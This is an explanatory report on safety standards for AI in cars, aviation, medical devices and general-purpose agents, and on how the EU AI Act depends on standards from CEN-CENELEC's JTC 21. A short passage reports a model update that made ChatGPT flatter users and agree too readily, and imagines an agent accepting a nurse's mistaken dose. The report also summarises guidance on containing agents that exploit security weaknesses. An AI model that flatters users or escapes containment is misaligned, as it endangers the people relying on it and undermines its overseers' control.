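Several newer documents address gaps in the older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. For example, a camera facing the low sun might not show a pedestrian clearly enough for the network to detect her. Under ISO 21448, a company must look for such triggering conditions, reduce the risk from those it finds, and test for those it hasn't thought of. It must also set its own target for how much risk may remain, so two companies can follow the standard and stop searching at different levels of remaining risk.

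ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, adds steps specific to AI in cars. A company has to derive safety requirements for the AI part, manage its data as carefully as its code, analyse how the part could fail, and monitor it after sale. For the pedestrian detector, this would include showing that the images cover the people and conditions on the roads where the car will drive. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. ISO normally converts it into one or withdraws it within six years.

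For other industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards and the second by adding other suitable methods, but nobody has yet identified adequate methods for the third. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes options and contains no requirements.

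The requirements are meant to come from the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for companies to use alongside the functional safety standards they already follow. Part 1 covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, much like a simple device that caps an infusion pump's rate. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

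Putting a simple device around a complicated one is often the best available solution, because engineers can certify the simple device by the old methods. This approach is less useful for the pedestrian detector. A laser scanner can stop a car for any object ahead, but at motorway speed the car would brake for plastic bags and might cause a crash behind it. To avoid that, the car has to tell a bag from a child, and it relies on the network to do so.

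### What aviation will accept

Aviation regulators have done the most to work out what evidence could replace requirements and code. EASA's approach is "learning assurance", a set of planned steps to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network will work on new data. Developers must keep training and testing data separate, check the data's quality, and record how each version of the network came from its data. They must also set a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs. That limit is meaningful only if the new inputs come from conditions like those in the data.

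EUROCAE and its American partner, SAE International, are writing a standard based on the same idea, designated both ED-324 and ARP6983. Progress has been slow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and planned publication for June 2026. EUROCAE still lists the document as a draft, now with a target of 31 December. The working group next meets on 7 December.

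The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning. It also goes no higher than level C, which excludes software whose failure could seriously injure or kill people (levels A and B). There is no agreement on those two levels. The committee said the limit was meant to protect against the uncertainties of a new technology, and EASA will also initially accept only applications below levels A and B.

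The 3/n rule gives another reason to stop there. A system failure associated with level C must happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours. If simulations were realistic enough, testers could show this with 300,000 hours without such a failure, which a hundred simulators could run in about four months. Showing that a system meets the limit associated with level B would take the same simulators 34 years. Regulators could therefore check a careful process against direct evidence of how the network performs up to level C, but above it they would have to rely mostly on the process.

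According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's main objection to the draft is that it puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on the finished network. The agency wants evidence about that network, including its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data covers every valid input. EASA has been more worried about whether the standard will be ready in time to support its own rules.

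The FAA has also worked through a real case with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, which built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A bad recommendation would have little effect, so the software is rated level D, one step above software with no effect on safety. Collins described the network's design, the conditions for using it, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

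The example is encouraging but unusually easy. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so engineers can compare its answers with the algorithm's. No such algorithm exists for detecting pedestrians, so people have to supply the right answers by labelling images.

EASA's binding rules are still some time away. The agency published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, with general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, but the agency had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular parts of aviation. Meanwhile, the agency's guidance is moving ahead of the standard. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, that extends to reinforcement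 learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and to operations where no person is present.

### Approving changes in advance

None of this solves the problem of a design that keeps changing, though medical regulators have made more progress on it. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

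Suppose a company sells a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining with images from new scanners, as long as each new version still detects at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. The company would have to submit a new application if it wanted the network to detect tumours as well.

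Such a plan works because somebody has agreed on the test and the pass mark beforehand. It wouldn't stop a company from gradually fitting its network to the test images, so the company needs to keep those images away from its developers or replace them from time to time. The plan also doesn't help when hospitals start seeing different patients and the company has changed nothing, a problem that requires monitoring after release.

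This was the position of the main documents in early December 2026:

| Document | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles without a fault | International standard, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Publicly available specification, December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Voluntary US standard, third edition 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in general | Technical report without requirements, January 2024 |
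| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same subject, with requirements | In preparation |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aviation, up to level C | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| EASA's first AI proposal | AI that assists or works with people in aviation | Consultation closed, final rules pending |
| FDA change control plans | Planned updates to medical devices | In use under a 2022 law |

### A safety case for a hospital shuttle

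UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to write a safety case and have someone independent assess it. It also lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. But it doesn't specify how many miles to test or how many crashes to tolerate.

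Suppose a hospital wants a driverless shuttle to carry visitors from the car park at up to 15 km/h. One part of its safety case might look like this:

- Claim: on this route, in daylight, the shuttle fails to stop for fewer than 1 in a million people who step in front of it.
- Argument: two systems would have to miss the same person. A camera network looks for people, and a separate laser scanner stops the shuttle for any object ahead. If each misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 and their misses are unrelated, both miss fewer than 1 in a million.
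- Evidence: testers moved dummies into the shuttle's path 3,000 times, and neither system missed one.
- Rebuttal: the misses may be related. A visitor who has collapsed on the road lies below the scanner's beam and looks unlike nearly all the pedestrians in the network's training images.

The argument's arithmetic is correct, and by the 3/n rule the tests support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for each system. The rebuttal is that the two systems' misses may be related. If the scanner misses 1 in 20 of the people the network misses, the combined rate could be 1 in 20,000, fifty times the claimed 1 in a million. Testing the claim directly would take 3 million encounters without a miss.

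The developer could lower the scanner's beam and repeat the tests with dummies lying down. It could also reduce the shuttle's speed to a walking pace and add a bumper that stops it on contact, so that a collision would rarely cause serious injury. The claim would then be about injuries instead of missed pedestrians, and would depend less on the network. An assessor should still ask who decided that 1 in a million was good enough, and whether the tests included dummies in wheelchairs.

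A safety case lets other people find the weak point, but only if they look for it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. He also found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Developers of AI with good crash statistics could easily make the same mistake.

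### Too vague to test?

The newer documents close some of the gaps better than others. The FDA's plans deal well with updates that a company can foresee. Records that link each network to its data help investigators find out which images it was trained on, but not why it missed a particular person. ISO 21448 requires companies to search for unexpected failures, but nobody can show that a search has found them all. The specification is still the hardest gap to close, because under most of these documents a company has to define good performance for itself.

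The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness, roughly the ability to keep working when inputs change, but it states no measures or limits. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that "robustness" means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable, and against which changes.

Two studies tested networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, the network looked for kidney cancer in tissue samples, and researchers tested it against six kinds of deliberate attack on the images. In the other, researchers trained a network to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American X-rays. Both networks were of the same general type, and both studies used the same measure of accuracy. But a good result in either study would be almost no evidence about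 the danger investigated in the other. A general standard that required only "robustness testing" would accept either study.

When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, European bodies had adopted only one international standard on robustness, an overview of methods for neural networks. A planned addition would cover deliberate attacks and changes in data, but the researchers doubted that it could be detailed enough for every use. They propose keeping general standards for shared terms and principles, and adding standards for each field that list the relevant changes and ways to test them. A public collection of methods, which developers could add to, would keep these standards up to date.

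One objection to a detailed list is that developers may design only for what is on it. A company could train its pedestrian detector on exactly the kinds of simulated rain in the standard and still not know how it handles sleet. Carmakers have exploited predictable tests before. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, contained software that recognised an emissions test. A vague requirement avoids this problem only because it specifies no test. With a detailed list, assessors can reduce the problem by keeping some test data secret and changing it regularly.

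Standards for a single field can also be imprecise. ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles, yet it leaves the company to choose its own limits. A committee could make "robust to rain" testable by requiring a detector to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians at distances of up to 40 metres in rain of up to 10 mm an hour. It could also require an independent laboratory to record at least 3,000 encounters without a miss. Engineers could then debate each number, and the committee would have to defend the 1 in 1,000 in public, which may be one reason why committees prefer the word "appropriate" to a numerical limit.

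## How does the EU AI Act rely on consensus standards, and has it worked?

The AI Act uses the word "appropriate" vaguely on purpose. Since 1985, the EU has limited many of its product laws to broad aims, called essential requirements, and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. The AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and the safe running of water supplies. Cars and aircraft mostly stay under their own EU laws, which are meant to incorporate the Act's requirements separately.

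### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

Suppose a company makes an AI controller for infusion pumps and wants to sell it in the EU. Article 15 of the Act requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The EU turns such an article into something the company can follow in eight steps:

1. The European Parliament and the member states' governments pass the essential requirements. For high-risk AI these are in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also obliges the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, to run a quality management system.
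2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks CEN and CENELEC for standards and sets a deadline.
3. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the drafts.
4. National bodies put each draft out for public enquiry, collect comments and vote.
5. They vote again on the final text, and larger countries' votes count for more. CEN and CENELEC can skip this vote after a favourable enquiry.
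6. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and against its own request.
7. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Providers that follow the standard then get a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.
8. A member state or the Parliament can still object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

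The seventh step, citation, gives the document its legal weight. Tretow (2026), in a German law journal, notes that privately written standards get their practical force only from this step. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the effect as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities.

The sixth step is a real but coarse check, because the European Commission can only accept the finished standard, in whole or in part, or reject it. The Commission described this step in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Its officials use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. If a standard meets the legal requirements,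 the Commission has no power to interfere in its technical content. It can comment while JTC 21 is drafting, and seven of its officials are registered as observers for that purpose.

If standards are late or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission adopt its own common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. In February the Commission was not planning any. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and said it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate.

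### The record since 2023

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request to match the final Act and extended the deadline to August. The two bodies missed that deadline too, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

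Besides being late, the drafts had problems with how detailed their technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and the structure and scope of individual drafts. About a dozen officials found these problems when they reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline.

In October 2025 the boards that supervise technical work at CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then make final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, there would be no formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in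 the next version of the standard.

Some of the committee's experts protested, understandably. ISO skips its final vote only if the enquiry led to no technical changes, but under the October measures, comments calling for such changes could be left until after publication. If a nurses' organisation pointed out that an alarm requirement would not work on a busy ward, the requirement could still be published in the standard and, if the Commission missed the flaw, acquire legal effect. CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry stayed open to everyone and that the measures were temporary. They had also consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups.

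The first standard to finish, EN 18286 on quality management, did get its formal vote. It went to enquiry in late 2025, and the vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to a catalogue entry. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July. The Official Journal citation followed on 14 October, in Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, almost three and a half years after the request.

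By then the EU had delayed the law's duties for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of those duties were due to start. It moved the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One stated reason for the delay was the missing standards.

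The European Commission first proposed in late 2025 that the duties start once standards were available, with a final date that would apply even without them. This would have been fair to companies waiting for instructions, but it would also have given committee members who wanted the law to start later a reason to delay the standards. The final version sets fixed dates, which give a slow committee less influence over the law, although the EU has now shown that it will change such dates.

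### Where the other standards stand

The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists JTC 21's main projects as of July. The table matches these projects to the ten subjects and adds later news. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

| Subject requested | Main JTC 21 project | Status |
|---|---|---|
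| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft issued May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to enquiry May 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development |
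| Robustness | No separate title on the list | Not finished |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

On 21 October, European Parliament Research still described everything except EN 18286 as under development.

The only finished standard is a management-system standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The pump company can now show that it has the right procedures for testing its controller and handling complaints, but the standard doesn't specify how accurate the controller must be. In its checklist, the Commission prefers requirements on products to requirements on companies, but it had little choice here because Article 17 is about how a company works.

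Standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind. The only accuracy project among the main ones covers computer vision, and a separate international project covers language. A controller that reads blood pressure and sets a drug rate uses neither computer vision nor language processing.

Companies will also have less time than the new dates suggest. As of June, the cybersecurity standard was scheduled for publication on 12 January 2027. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If it cites the cybersecurity standard as quickly, companies will have less than eight months to apply it before the first high-risk duties start. A company selling AI for recruitment might manage that, but it would be harder for one that has to repeat tests on equipment controlling a water supply.

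### What the drafts leave to the provider

The draft standard on risk management would require a provider to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and check that the controls work. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the provider must also establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability". The company, rather than the standards committee, would therefore decide how much risk is acceptable, as medical device makers already do. But a medical regulator or notified body usually reviews the device maker's decision before the device goes on sale, while for most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the provider does the assessment itself.

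The cybersecurity draft is more concrete. It describes how to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, such as corrupting the training data or feeding the system inputs designed to cause a mistake, and it has a chapter on testing. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider can use other measures if it justifies them in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences change every year, but it will be hard to reconcile with a checklist meant to leave no room for arbitrary choices.

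A provider will also have to use several of these standards together, and the officials who reviewed the drafts in 2025 worried about how well they fit. JTC 21 has a Technical Coherence Forum, which seems to be its closest equivalent to an architectural review committee. It is also preparing a report on how the standards relate to one another and to the Act. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes that report as purely informative, with no requirements, guidance or presumption of conformity.

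### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The international management system standard ISO/IEC 42001 had existed since 2023, but the Commission decided that it could not satisfy Article 17, the Act's quality management requirement. Its definition of "risk" and the purpose of its management system differed fundamentally from the Act's.

ISO's management-system standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose the pump controller gives a dangerous dose once in 100,000 days of use. Under the ISO definition, a company might see a risk of lawsuits and lost sales, and buy insurance. The insurance would limit the company's losses, but the patient would be just as likely to be harmed, and just as badly, so the risk under the Act would be unchanged.

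Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001 do assess how their AI affects individuals and society, but they decide what to do about the results in light of their own policies. The system that Article 17 requires, however, must ensure compliance with the Act, including testing, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

Companies that have already adopted ISO/IEC 42001 won't have to start again. DIN's edition of the draft EN 18286 has separate annexes mapping its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality standard. But ISO/IEC 42001 alone, even with a certificate, gives no presumption of conformity.

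JTC 21 also turned down joint development with ISO and the IEC of two key standards for the Act, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Because of these decisions, European companies that sell abroad may have to follow two sets of documents on similar subjects, which the WTO's principle of coherence is meant to prevent. The Commission prefers international standards where they match the law, but it had good reason to think that they didn't on risk, because a standard aimed at protecting the company would have given legal cover for managing the wrong risks.

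### Private drafts and public law

If a private committee's document can determine whether a company is presumed to obey the law, people affected by it may reasonably ask to see it and to know who wrote it. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice partly support these requests.

The first case arose after James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, used crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building. Part of the dispute depended on a harmonised standard for such material, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text that a private body had written. In October 2016 the Court decided that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It relied on the Commission's role in starting, monitoring and approving work on the standard.

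After this, the Commission tightened its procedures. It revised its template for requests, gave officials new guidance on checking standards, and moved citations to the legislation section of the Official Journal.

In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, partly to protect copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that form part of EU law, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The Commission accepts that it must now disclose such standards, which should include EN 18286.

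Neither judgment settled what the public may see while a standard is still a draft. The Commission argues that the right of access doesn't yet apply because a draft has no legal effect, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was less sure. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

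The Commission's distinction is legally sound but unsatisfying in practice, because most of the important choices are made during drafting. A patients' group that first sees the reasons for an accuracy requirement after the standard is published can ask for a revision, but by then companies will have built products to fit the text and will have good reason to oppose changing it.

### Who sits on JTC 21?

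The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a July 2025 complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors business lobbying. The group said that large technology companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the Commission had done too little about it. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Earlier that year, it had reported that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies.

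The Commission replied that it holds no official statistics on whom the experts represent. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person. But the reply also cited a survey by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

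Both figures could be roughly right, although they seem to contradict each other, because they come from different dates and a self-employed consultant could count as a corporate interest in one and as an independent in the other. The survey is weak evidence that industry is in the minority, since its results are on a platform that requires a login and the reply doesn't report how many experts answered. The complainant's count also comes from an organisation with a case to make.

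The October 2025 measures gave six drafts to a small group, whose employers matter more than those of everyone on the list, so even an accurate headcount would measure the wrong thing. At the IETF, anyone can count the companies behind a proposal, as with the eight presenters of the agentproto charter. Under JTC 21's code of conduct, however, participants who use what they learned there are not to reveal who the others are or whom those people represent, unless the person agrees or the official minutes include it.

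Organisations other than big technology companies also take part in the committee, and some lead parts of its work. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, convenes the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the drafts on risk management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the working groups, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. The fourth organisation with a formal role, the environmental coalition ECOS, mostly follows the work.

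EU grants pay for much of this. The four organisations together receive an average of about €4.2 million a year, but that covers standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. The Commission concedes that the organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process. Their presence also doesn't guarantee a voice for the people most exposed to safety-critical AI, because a consumer expert who follows AI in general may know little about how nurses use infusion pumps.

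### The Ombudsman's decision

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will be key to carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

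These suggestions don't bind the Commission, and they don't bind CEN and CENELEC either, since the Ombudsman supervises only EU institutions. The Commission does have some influence over the standards bodies because it gives them grants, and its request already obliges them to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. It could ask for a breakdown of employers in the same report.

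The Commission had two main objections to treating JTC 21 like one of its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and this rule would exclude people who work for AI providers, who have much of the technical knowledge. Publishing documents could also damage the business of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. Both objections have some force against the full set of demands, but they are weak arguments against publishing how many experts each company employs on each draft, since that would exclude nobody and reveal no text that anyone could sell.

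Openness would not solve everything, because published minutes can show who argued for a value judgement but cannot give those people the authority to make it. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) examine the use of product standards in a law that also protects fundamental rights, and still see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.

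### Failed consensus or an unusually hard request?

The simplest explanation for the delay is that the Commission asked for too much too soon. It gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months to cover ten subjects. The committee that wrote DO-178C needed more than six years to revise a standard the industry had used for decades. JTC 21 started from a proposed law, had to adjust when the final Act came out in 2024, and received the updated request only after the first deadline had passed. The extension then gave it about two months.

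The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for giving companies guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Requirements for high-risk systems are harder to draft when it is unclear which systems they will cover.

The subject was also difficult, because the same standards have to work for a pump controller and for software that sorts job applications. The experts writing aviation's machine-learning standard had a narrower task and haven't finished either.

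Some other European standards took less time, which supports this explanation. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1736* (2026) cited six standards for digital product passports, which are electronic records that travel with a product, about two years after the Commission had requested them. Most are interface standards, on subjects such as identifiers and data exchange, where every company gains if the parts connect. The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products, appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That was less than two years after the request, compared with more than three for EN 18286.

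The difficulty of the subject only partly explains the delay. CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure because the normal one was not going to produce the standards in time. Broad agreement is slow to reach when people disagree about aims as well as methods, and companies that would rather not have the law lose little by prolonging the discussion. There is no public evidence that any company did so in JTC 21, but because the minutes are closed, this is only weak evidence that none did.

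The order in which the standards are being finished is more informative than the delay. The committee first agreed on how a company should organise itself. Its risk management draft describes a process and leaves the provider to decide what risk is acceptable. This is partly sensible, because no single number could suit every product. It is also to be expected, because the committee's members can agree that risks need managing but have no mandate to decide how many injuries are tolerable. More time would probably produce better tests of accuracy and robustness, but it wouldn't give the committee that mandate.

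The Commission would find it hard to write common specifications alone. Its officials answer to elected politicians, so they have a better claim than JTC 21 to set a limit on harm, but they have fewer engineers and would need to ask many of the same companies for advice. The Commission could instead set the few limits that are political decisions and ask JTC 21 for ways to measure whether a system stays within them.

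The Act could also have taken effect without the standards, which are voluntary. The EU postponed the duties because companies would otherwise have had to guess what authorities would accept, which would have been hardest for small companies. The choice was understandable, but it made the start date of legal duties depend partly on voluntary standards. For the uses on the Act's list, the postponement is 16 months, during which a company may put a system into service without meeting the requirements that the standards were supposed to explain.

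## Are there consensus standards for general-purpose models and agents?

The AI Act's high-risk rules suit a product with a stated use, such as a controller for infusion pumps. A general-purpose model has no single use, because its developer trains it on a huge mixture of text, images and code, and customers apply it to jobs the developer may never have thought of. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task by itself, for example by reading a patient's record and sending an order to a pump.

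No consensus standard yet specifies how safe a general-purpose model or agent must be. ISO/IEC 42001 covers only the procedures of the companies that develop them. Most of the other documents come from governments, government-appointed experts, or the developers themselves.

### Why a model is harder to standardise than a pump

Standards are harder to write for general-purpose agents than for devices such as infusion pumps, whose functions a committee can list. A hospital might ask one agent to summarise notes, order supplies and adjust a drug rate, and each job needs its own tests and definition of a serious error. Roberts and Ziosi found the same difficulty with fairness in language models. A bias in the model carries over into every system that companies build on it, but what counts as fair depends on the use, so no single formula works for all of them.

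People also keep discovering new abilities in a model after its training has finished. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions for an OpenAI model, and its score on one test rose from 18% to 79%. Dangerous abilities can be discovered in the same way. A test result therefore shows only what the model did with one set of instructions and tools, and the model may be able to do much more with others.

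Developers also change their models often, and a hospital that uses a model over the internet may have little control over when this happens. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's pre-release tests had not measured this tendency. If a similar update changed an agent on a hospital ward, the agent might start accepting a nurse's mistaken dose, and the hospital's tests of the previous version wouldn't reveal the problem.

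Finally, a few developers hold much of the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. A standards committee would find it harder to work this way, because its members cannot debate evidence that only one of them has seen.

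### Protocols, identity and security

Interface standards for agents are the furthest along. The Model Context Protocol is already widely used, regardless of who controls it, and the IETF has begun work on how software finds agents. These documents cover messages but not the agent's judgement.

In the United States, the main government effort is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and standards that doesn't regulate products. It launched a programme for agents in February 2026 with NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes in more detail:

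1. Industry-led standards: NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps, writes voluntary guidelines and promotes American leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Open protocols: NIST works on barriers to connecting agents, while the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source software.
3. Research: NIST studies how to identify agents and check their authority, and develops security evaluations.

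The purpose is to get people to adopt agents with confidence and to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Both aims give NIST a reason to care about security, since few hospitals will connect an agent that attackers can hijack, but neither requires it to set a limit on how often an agent may injure someone.

NIST first asked for comments on agent security and on a concept paper about identity, then started a series of posts on identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. This work could help a hospital establish which agent sent an order and on whose behalf, but not whether the order was right.

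The most concrete guidance, also from October, is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Developers should give an agent access only to what its task requires, expect it to find and exploit security weaknesses, and be able to shut it down quickly. After an incident, they should check that their containment works before letting the agent resume. The guidance calls AI "super intelligence" because of a White House campaign to rename the technology (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026).

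The agencies tell each organisation to set its own criteria for incident severity, and leave shared severity scores to future work. Until shared scores exist, two companies could grade the same event differently.

### Methods for testing, and NIST's "zero drafts"

Standards bodies have published little on how to test general-purpose models. Roberts and Ziosi point out that the 2024 ISO/IEC specification on treating bias doesn't focus on language models. The IEEE, an engineers' association that writes standards, has a project on criteria for evaluating language models.

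NIST is trying to speed up AI standards work by writing the early drafts itself. In its "zero drafts" experiment, NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments from anyone who sends them, and revises the text before offering it to a standards body. *AI Standards Zero Drafts* (Dunietz) calls this a "pre-standardization effort". The process could help a patients' group that has time to send written comments but not to attend two years of meetings. But the group's influence may not last, because NIST expects the standards body to change the text, and that body's usual members will decide how.

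The pilot has two drafts, one on documentation and one on testing. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) lists what developers should or could disclose about models and datasets. NIST took comments on it until 16 September. The testing draft is still an outline. It will offer a general framework in which organisations define their own requirements and objectives, and it won't focus on specific test methods. NIST's page on the project dates from March 2025, so the first full draft took about 16 months, and the formal process hasn't started.

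Government institutes for AI safety and security do more of the testing. The 2024 paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that they could strengthen standards work because they combine technical staff with government authority and don't depend on income from selling standards. The paper compares three groupings. A group of like-minded governments could act quickly and with expertise but would have little legitimacy in other countries. A group including the US and China would be intermediate in both speed and legitimacy. A worldwide body like the ISO/IEC committee would have the most legitimacy but would be slow and lack expertise.

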